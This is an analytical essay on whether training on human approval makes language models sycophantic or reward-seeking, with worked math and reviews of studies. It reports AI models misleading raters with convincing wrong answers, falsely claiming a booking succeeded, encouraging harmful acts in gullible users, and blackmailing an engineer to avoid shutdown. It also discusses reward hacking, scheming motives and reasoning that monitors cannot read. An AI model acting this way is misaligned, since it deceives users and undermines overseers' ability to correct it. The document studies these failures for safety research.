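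Optimization can amplify a tilt in the reward but doesn't create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt back to the raters. For each comparison between an agreeing answer and a correction, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these across comparisons. If raters' choices fit the usual formula, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. If the choices fit the formula badly, the rule can fail. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten are mildly pleasant and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it loses 99% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. Raters can therefore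 prevent a tilt towards flattery by almost always rejecting the most servile answers, even if they mildly prefer the other agreeing answers to corrections.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. If they are right, professionals would face the same problem, since a client who judges an auditor's verdict on the client's own accounts is in the same position.

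The researchers used questions from Anthropic's earlier work on sycophancy. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. In others, the user replies to an answer by asking whether the model is sure. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from the same model told to put accuracy first. They scored these with three open reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

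They then had a separate model write $n$ answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-$n$. As $n$ grew, the model became more sycophantic where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

These results support the mechanism better than they support the exact percentage. Instructions to support the user may have made the answers warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that rather than for agreeing. The reward models were also small by commercial standards. On the other 60–70% of prompts, they scored correction as high as agreement or higher, so the same training should make a model more willing to contradict people there.

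Shapira and colleagues propose to remove the effect by subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$c = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

For example, if every agreeing answer leads by 0.1, the penalty is exactly 0.1. The model then agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. The paper proves that, of all policies with this property, the penalised one is closest in KL divergence to the policy RLHF would have produced without the penalty. It does not test the penalty, but it cites earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$. To use the penalty, a developer needs to know during training when the user is wrong, and to detect agreement reliably even when the model only hints at it. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.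 The penalty also does not reduce sycophancy that the base model already had.

### Counting episodes

The reply to the argument from professionals relies partly on Cotra's figure of millions or billions of training cycles, but the published figures for training on approval are much smaller.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. But according to *DeepSeek-R1*, all of those rewards came from rules, such as checks on the final answer to a mathematics problem. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, which covered at most about 205,000 answers if the batch size stayed at 512. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon whose RLHF stage scored 3,840 answers in each of 29 rounds, or about 111,000 in total. The RLHF stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran for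 around 30 steps of 2,048 answers, or about 61,000. It compared every pair among the 16 answers to each prompt, which required around 460,000 judgements.

The table compares these with what people might receive over forty years. The figures for the auditor and the doctor are illustrative assumptions. The figure for internal signals is based on a cautious version of Byrnes's guess that people feel real or imagined approval thousands of times a day.

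| Source of feedback | Signals |
|---|---|
| Auditor, ten client verdicts a year | 400 |
| RLHF in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | about 61,000 |
| RLHF by Chang and colleagues | about 111,000 |
| Preference rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* | up to about 205,000 |
| Family doctor, 25 patients a day, 220 days a year | 220,000 |
| R1-Zero, verifiable rewards only | about 5.3 million |
| Internal approval signals, 1,000 a day | 14.6 million |

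The number of approval signals distinguishes a model from an auditor if we count only what clients say, but not from a busy doctor who can see whether each patient leaves happy. If Byrnes is even roughly right, people receive far more approval signals than these models did. Other companies may train on approval for much longer without publishing the figures. The low numbers are partly deliberate, though. Both *DeepSeek-R1* and Chang and colleagues describe keeping this kind of training short, or leaving it until last, because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws.

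The number of adjustments is smaller still. Chang and colleagues updated the weights twice per round, or about 58 times over the whole RLHF stage. Each update combined the scores of about 1,900 answers, which averages out much of the noise. Over that stage, the model's win rate on a creative writing test, judged by another AI model, rose from 39% to 53%. A model can therefore change noticeably with far fewer than a million adjustments, so the case for worrying about selection shouldn't depend on there being that many.

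Whether the signals agree matters more. In the earlier example, 39 steps of 0.1 in the same direction raised the log-odds by 3.9. If each step had been equally likely to go up or down, the log-odds would typically have ended within about 0.6 of their starting value, and a drift of 3.9 would have taken around 1,500 steps. A person's signals come from clients, friends, former teachers and imagined colleagues, who often want different things, and people have other drives too. In an RLHF stage, a single number determines the direction of every update.

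Developers can base the reward on more than approval. In the last 400 steps of R1's training, DeepSeek used reward models to score answers to general questions and rules to score answers in mathematics, coding and logic. This somewhat resembles an auditor's mixed motives, and it may well protect the model's ability to reason. But approval still supplied nearly all of the reward on questions with no checkable answer, which include most requests for advice.

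Training signals also change a model's weights directly, so the model can't consider and reject them as an auditor can a complaint. Even if the model writes in its reasoning that the rater is mistaken, the update after a low score makes both that reasoning and the answer less likely.

### Hiring and promotion

People go through selection for approval as well, in a form that closely resembles best-of-$n$. A firm that interviews 100 applicants and hires the one the partners like best is doing what a developer does when keeping the highest-scoring of 100 answers. Shapira and colleagues show, in effect, that picking the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of an answer by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives the KL divergence from the base model, provided there are no ties:

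$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of two candidates gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the starting distribution, the best of ten gives 1.4, and the best of 100 gives about 3.6. Raising the rate of reassurance from 2% to 98% over 78 steps of training gives about 3.7. By this measure, hiring the best of 100 applicants seems to select nearly as strongly as those 78 steps.

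That comparison is misleading, because KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities, including changes that don't affect ratings. Suppose a base model is equally likely to open an answer in any of 50 ways, and training makes it always use one. That adds $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats, to the KL divergence, even if raters don't care how an answer opens. Two methods can therefore produce the same figure while changing different things, so a KL figure from best-of-$n$ is not directly comparable with one from reinforcement learning.

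The same problem arises with the job interview. Suppose 2% of 100 applicants are flatterers, and a flatterer beats an equally good rival 52.5% of the time. If we extend the formula for raters' choices to all 100 applicants, each one's chance of being hired is proportional to $e$ raised to their score. The probability of hiring a flatterer is then only about 2.2%, so the hiring decision has the same effect on flattery as one idealized training step. Nearly all of the 3.6 nats of selection favoured other things that made the winner likeable, including luck on the day.

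A career has few such steps. If hiring and four promotions all work this way, flatterers will make up about 3.3% of those who reach the top. But selection among people can be severe. If the firm favours flattery so strongly that a flatterer beats an equally good rival 73% of the time, the figure is about 75%.

Even then, the firm has to start again with its next intake, because new applicants come from the same population as before. Again, 2% of them are flatterers, unless juniors have learned from watching who gets promoted. Each training step, by contrast, starts with the model that the previous step produced. A developer can also run any number of identical copies of the finished model, while the firm can't turn its best-liked auditor into its whole staff. A client who doubts one auditor can ask another with a different history, but every copy of the model has the same weights, including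 any lean towards reassurance it learned from its raters.

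## Whether a model selected for approval comes to want approval

Suppose an accounting assistant finishes training and reassures nearly every client. It may have a habit of opening with good news, or it may want clients to be pleased and write whatever it expects to please them. Both would have earned the same ratings in training, so we can't tell which is true from its behaviour alone. But if a client made it clear that bad news was welcome, a model with the habit would still reassure them, while a model that wanted approval would mention the missing contracts.

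A model that wants approval and a model that only has a habit of flattering would also behave more differently as they became more capable. Like the auditor in the two-motive example, the model that wants approval would flatter more as flattery won it more approval, and would adopt better ways of flattering as it found them. The model with only a habit would have no reason to look for better ways.

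Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give a usable definition of wanting in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A model has a motivation for X if something inside it makes it more likely to take actions that it expects to lead to X. The definition is meant for predicting behaviour and doesn't require the network to have separate parts for beliefs and desires. A motivation can be as narrow as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one.

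Strong selection can produce a desire that is easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about getting enough food, but food is now fairly cheap, and most people stop eating when they are full. A model might want approval in the same limited way and be content with a polite thank-you.

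Selection can also make a model want something other than what it was selected for. In the *Appendices* to the 2022 scenario about Magma, Cotra cites an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow during training, and when the agent later had to choose between gems and yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects.

### Cotra's case for wanting the score

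Cotra doubts that such near misses will last when training is varied and raters' mistakes favour a model that aims at the score, as in Karnofsky's example. Better raters wouldn't remove this advantage, because the model only has to satisfy the best-informed raters the developer can find. Cotra imagines the medieval Catholic Church training a model with its most brilliant scholars as raters. The model would still do best by telling the scholars what they believed.

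Using many different raters helps somewhat more. If a model can't guess whether a liberal or a conservative will rate its answer, it has less to gain from slanting the answer either way. But Cotra points out that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

Training on more varied tasks may make a model more likely to aim for whatever scores well. On a narrow range of tasks, a model can do well by following a few simple rules, and a careful developer might even ensure that honesty is always rewarded. A wide range includes many situations those rules don't cover, and Cotra expects that figuring out what will score well would then work better than following rules. Mallen and Shlegeris make a similar argument, comparing it to the way language models learn general patterns rather than memorizing texts. They add that developers may compute reward in only a few ways. A model could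 then reach the top score with a separate motive for each, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the reward model when it chats.

Cotra says that evidence for the other side would be persuasive if researchers showed that a model can recognize red, rewarded it for approaching red things, and correctly predicted that it would approach purple things instead. They would have to do this many times, in different domains. The maze experiment does not meet this standard, because going for yellow earned full reward during training.

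Sceptics need only show that training often falls short of the highest score, which is easier than predicting how it will fall short in each case. Mallen and Shlegeris think it does fall short. They say many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, because the models never tried them.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

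Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) questions an assumption in Cotra's argument. In the update rule described earlier, reward is a number that determines how far and in which direction the weights move, not something the model receives. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded answer, and that computation need not have anything to do with reward. Mallen and Shlegeris borrow his example of a robot with a circuit that reaches for trash when trash is in view. Rewarding the robot for picking up trash strengthens that circuit, but it needn't make the robot want rewards.

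On this view, a model could earn approval early in training mainly through honest and considerate answers, and so come to value honesty before it is any good at misleading people. When it later became able to tell that misleading a rater would be rewarded, it wouldn't try, because it wouldn't want to mislead anyone. Training would then have no deception to reinforce.

One objection is that varied training also rewards trying new things in case they work, which would push the model towards the tactics it avoids. Alex Turner answers that agents may learn to be choosy about what they try. He, for example, is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

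The experiments on rare behaviours in the last section support part of this story. But the story only holds if honesty comes first, and a base model probably flatters from its first batch of answers. The story is therefore more reassuring about elaborate deception than about flattery.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks the idea that models will aim at reward deserves attention, since training reinforces high reward, but that others have given it too much weight. He expects models to care about reward to some extent but to get most of their motivation from more concrete goals. Things a model observes directly should be easier for it to adopt as goals, and during an episode it sees text and images but not its reward. He says that, for a similar reason, people find it easier to care about children than about genes.

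A critic replied that the comparison is unfair, because people knew nothing about genes while evolution was shaping them, whereas a model can know that it is in training and what reward is. People also want to leave a legacy, although they will never observe it. The critic thought models were about as likely as not to learn to aim at reward, and agreed that Ngo's points are reasons not to be certain that they will.

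Ngo's objection is weaker against approval than against reward, because a model reads users' thanks, complaints and repeated questions. It could come to want satisfied users without having any concept of reward, and that would be enough to make it flatter them.

### Three motives and one mistake in a hundred

In the behavioral selection model, a motive gains influence over a model's behaviour if acting on it causes training to strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. They find that very different motives can all lead to the highest reward. The agent might want reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It might have a long-term goal and seek high scores as a means to it, which they call scheming. Or it might have a "kludge", a patchwork of narrow motives that together produce top scores.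 The motive the developers intended, such as following instructions, earns less reward than any of these wherever disobedience scores higher.

How much worse matters a lot, and so does how likely each motive was at the start. Suppose the accounting assistant could end up with any of three motives:

- **Care for the task:** it wants the client to have accurate accounts.
- **Rule-following:** it reports whatever the accounting standards require it to report.
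- **Desire for the score:** it wants a high rating.

The raters are right on 99% of episodes, and on those all three motives lead to the same answer, which scores 1. On the other 1%, the raters mistake a reassuring answer for a correct one. A model that wants a high score still scores 1 there, and a model that cares about the task scores 0. A model that follows rules scores 0.5 on average, because half the time its standards don't require the unwelcome finding. Across all episodes, the average score is 1 for the model that wants a high score, 0.99 for the one that cares about the task, and 0.995 for the one that follows rules.

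We can treat each motive's influence as a share that grows by the idealized step from the last section. If motive $i$ starts with share $s_i$ and has average score $\bar r_i$, its share after $t$ steps is

$$s_i(t) = \frac{s_i\,e^{\eta \bar r_i t}}{\sum_j s_j\,e^{\eta \bar r_j t}}$$

Suppose the base model's habits make care for the task the most likely motive at 70%, with rule-following at 29% and desire for the score at 1%. With $\eta = 1$, the shares change like this:

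| Steps | Care for the task | Rule-following | Desire for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 58 | 63% | 35% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% |

Desire for the score has the highest average score from the beginning, but after 58 steps, about as many updates as Chang and colleagues made in their RLHF stage, it still has less than 2% of the influence. After 400 steps, as many as DeepSeek ran with preference rewards, rule-following has the most influence, although it is neither the most likely motive at the start nor the best at scoring. The real numbers could be very different, because the step size in this example is arbitrary and nobody knows the starting shares. But the example shows how the highest-scoring motive can still be unlikely when training ends.

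If a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes have mistaken raters, desire for the score overtakes care for the task after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\eta\,\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{s_{\text{task}}}{s_{\text{score}}}$$

steps, which is about 425 in the example. Making raters' mistakes ten times rarer raises this to about 4,250. Making desire for the score ten times less likely at the start raises it only to about 655, because the starting shares enter through a logarithm. So a good start can protect a model through a short period of training on approval, but in a long one the error rate matters more.

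The example leaves out two possibilities. First, if the raters' mistakes are all of one kind, the model may learn an exception, such as caring about accurate accounts except when the client is a software company, and score as well as a model that wanted the score. Mistakes of many kinds would require many exceptions, which is where Cotra's point about variety applies. Second, the model could change its beliefs rather than its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a well-meaning model that loses reward for refusing to write a fixed answer into its code might conclude that its developers wanted fixed answers. Such a model would stop writing them once the developers convinced it otherwise.

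### Where the starting probabilities come from

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their approach to Bayesian inference, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. They warn against simply predicting the motive that selection favours most. They think the habits current models learn from human writing still have a substantial influence after reinforcement learning.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more specific account of those habits. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to simulate many different characters. Later training draws out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If this is right, the candidate motives mostly come from characters in human writing, who want approval among other things and often care about their work. The model would then start out rather like a new employee, but we still wouldn't know how long its initial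 motives would last under training that rewarded something else.

Other considerations support different answers. A single general motive, such as wanting reward, may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of special cases, but special cases are faster to apply because the model doesn't have to work out what will score well. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which seems to make scheming more likely. One commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless we know which goals networks tend to learn. Nobody has measured how much any of these considerations matters.

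The model also leaves out what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that culture will matter for AIs once they can share memories and keep learning after release, and notes that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from biological selection. For example, some auditors very much want to reconcile a ledger, although evolution didn't select for that desire.

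### Whether safe motives have to be human ones

Byrnes argued that people's desire for approval keeps them honest because of its distinctive form, and that developers don't know how to copy it. In a November 2025 essay, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safety may not depend on a close copy. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give AIs strange drives that will lead powerful AIs to disaster.

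Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange, and that an AI with almost any long-term goal could do terrible things if it pursued the goal hard enough. But developers don't have to build AIs that pursue their own vision of the future. They can aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and the most important motives for this are the ones that make an AI refuse to do certain things. An AI with a rule against lying checks whether the answer it is about to give is a lie. It doesn't try to reduce the number of lies in the world, so it would tell the truth now even if this led it to lie five times later.

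An auditor who simply refuses to omit material findings isn't weighing craft against approval, as the auditor in the two-motive example is, so a larger gain from flattery doesn't change what they report. A client has little reason to care whether the refusal comes from pride, religion or something no human has ever felt. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they are sometimes fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

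Such a rule has to define what it forbids, and a strong desire for approval creates a temptation to do things that fall just outside the definition. An auditor who won't omit a finding may still put it in a note on page 40, where few readers will see it. Carlsmith discusses this problem at length for AIs that pursue ambitious goals, and doesn't claim to have solved it. He also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

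He is optimistic because fairly simple training has already produced models that mostly behave well, even in situations somewhat unlike their training. Models also learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early on, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them want it. He argues that people who count every alarming episode as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many times nothing alarming happened. That seems fair, but we'd also expect a model that wanted approval to behave well in ordinary use, as long as honest work was the easiest way to get approval.

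### Evidence from models that learned to cheat

Developers could try to separate these motives by creating situations in which doing the task properly does not earn the highest score. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept the offer. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a model with longer-term aims might also refuse. One reader of their essay suggested building a set of such tests, and guessed that models trained in ways that encourage cheating would take the reward more often than others.

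Most of the existing evidence instead concerns reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production training can lead to wider misalignment. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in chat. This looks more like a mix of motives than a single desire for reward. It also means that such a model's good behavior in chat is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

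*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar spread. Misalignment scores rose clearly around the point when a model learned to hack, and models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The experimenters trained some models with prompts describing hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and those models ended up with scores very close to those of models that had never hacked.

This is hard to explain if reward alone determines what a model comes to want, and easier if training selects a character. A model that cheats against its instructions may become more like the sort of character who cheats, whereas cheating with permission wouldn't teach it that character. If so, raters who reward flattery in a model that knows it should be candid may also teach it other misconduct. But the tests measured misconduct in general, so they don't show whether any of the models came to want reward.

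The researchers also trained a model on synthetic documents to instil the belief that hacking was acceptable. The model professed this belief when asked directly, and maintained it through adversarial prompts and debate. It also judged its own hacks more favourably. Yet the training did not protect the model against misalignment from reward hacking. We should therefore be careful about treating a model's account of its own values as evidence of its motives.

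Researchers can also look in a model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it will be graded, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that thinks about its graders may increasingly do so without writing it down. Lindsey's team is putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

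### Teaching models reasons as well as answers

If professionals stay honest partly because they care about more than approval, developers could try to give models something else to care about. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts. Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that the models' safety training had mostly consisted of ordinary chat and hadn't covered situations in which a model acts on its own, so the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma wasn't named Claude.

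The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also discussed its values and the reasons for its choice. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (fragments of text) reduced it to about 1%.

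They also tried choosing the examples with the preference model that stood in for human approval in Anthropic's RLHF. This worked even worse than the first attempt. The team thinks the preference model, like Claude itself, was bad at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

A quite different set of examples, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked best. Training on only 3 million tokens of them again cut misbehaviour to about 1%, even though these examples, unlike the earlier ones, did not resemble the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

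In separate experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Many of the stories described how an AI set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This comes closer than the other experiments to giving a model several motives, since the stories describe a whole character. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

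The improvement also survived further reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks designed to reward harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training that rewards flattery or cheating would be a harder test, and the researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it. In the three-motive example, their methods make good motives more likely at the start but leave the raters' mistakes as common as before. The researchers list making rewards consistent with the constitution as a remaining problem.

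The effects of training also differ in how well they carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what "you" think than when they asked what Claude thinks, which suggests that it hadn't fully taken on the character they were teaching.

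Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is more cautious than the earlier assessment from the same company, but the two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training didn't carry over. An auditor who takes pride in careful work will usually be just as careful with the next client, but a developer who has taught a model to care about accurate accounts would still need to check whether it also cares about accurate medical advice.

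## What training on approval has done to the quality of answers

If raters like a model's answers better after training, the answers may have improved, or the model may only have got better at pleasing raters. To find out which, researchers have to measure approval and quality separately, on the same answers. This is easiest when a task has a right answer that the researchers know and the raters don't.

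### Answers that only look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and hired people to judge the answers the models gave before and after RLHF to 250 questions from each task. The 35 judges for the passage task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. The ten judges for the programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

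The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on general preferences collected on a public website where people compare chatbots. The other was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about passages like these. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

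| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After the task-specific training, raters were wrong more than half the time. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their programs were also harder to read. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's attempt was clearer and passed 58% of the official tests.

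Later work has weakened half of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only raise its score by making its answers more convincing.

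They then repeated the training on general preferences, but gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from being able to read the passage. The reward model had learned only what people liked, so this is some of the clearest evidence that training on human preferences can improve real quality.

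In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that it hid the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, since real raters can't check a long document in the time they have. The second point has some force, because an auditor's client can't check much either. But an auditor can read the contracts, while the model being trained mostly couldn't read the passage. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. They also say they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect on programs, where shortening affected only about a third of the problems. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training can make wrong work more convincing.

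### Ratings before and after the purchase

Many answers look fine until someone acts on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a shopping assistant that could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. They trained it on 10,000 comparisons made by a larger language model simulating customers. In one version, the customers rated the assistant right after deciding what to buy, while in the other they first learned whether the product met their needs.

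The team then tested both versions with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the assistant once when they decided and again after they learned the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
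| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A product that failed the requirement counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and a suitable product as up to 1, depending on its price. On this scale, customers of the first assistant would have done better, on average, to buy nothing, because it had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Yet customers were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants when they left, so a survey taken then would not have shown the difference.

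The method can use outcomes simulated by a model instead of real ones. The simulation can be inaccurate, as long as the assistant's answer can't influence it, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. Such a simulation is harder to arrange for an audit, where the consequences of a missed fraud may take years to appear and depend on many other people.

Training on immediate ratings also reduced the true utility of assistants that recommended restaurants and advised on courses. But the harm from training on shopping carried over only weakly to unrelated tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the shopping assistant's average score fell from 0.44 to 0.43, while training with hindsight raised it to 0.50. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports effects that varied between sets of prompts. RLHF raised the share of answers that got a perfect satisfaction rating, but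 also made paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, 57.8% more common and unverified claims 55.6% more common. On two other sets of prompts, these and other kinds of misleading language all increased by less than 10%.

### Users who are easy to please

Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of those of paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users and a small, safety-trained model. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

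In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot to support them in something harmful, such as taking drugs. At first the researchers had all users reward encouragement. Then they had only 2% do so, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it needed only some cue that distinguished the two groups.

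Two remedies did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

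Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. Even a random sample of 1,000 real conversations would include only about 20 with susceptible users, so the average would barely reflect what happened in those 20.

The researchers wrote the feedback themselves, so the study shows what training does when users are gullible, but not how many such users there are. They call one of the settings unrealistic and note that a model usually has no information about its paid annotators and has to rely on tactics that work on most people, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves. An auditor knows the client personally, and so is closer to a model trained on its users. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this study, accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only how much of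 it appears in standard training on annotators' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something milder happened with real users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

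OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

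OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The model did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when user tests looked good.

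The episode shows that a model can please users in a trial and still be worse for them. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

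### Training on live reactions

Companies have kept training on users' behaviour, though often on something more informative than a thumbs-up. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In 2026 the company extended the idea to Composer, a model that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' reactions, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. In a trial that assigned users to different versions, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often.

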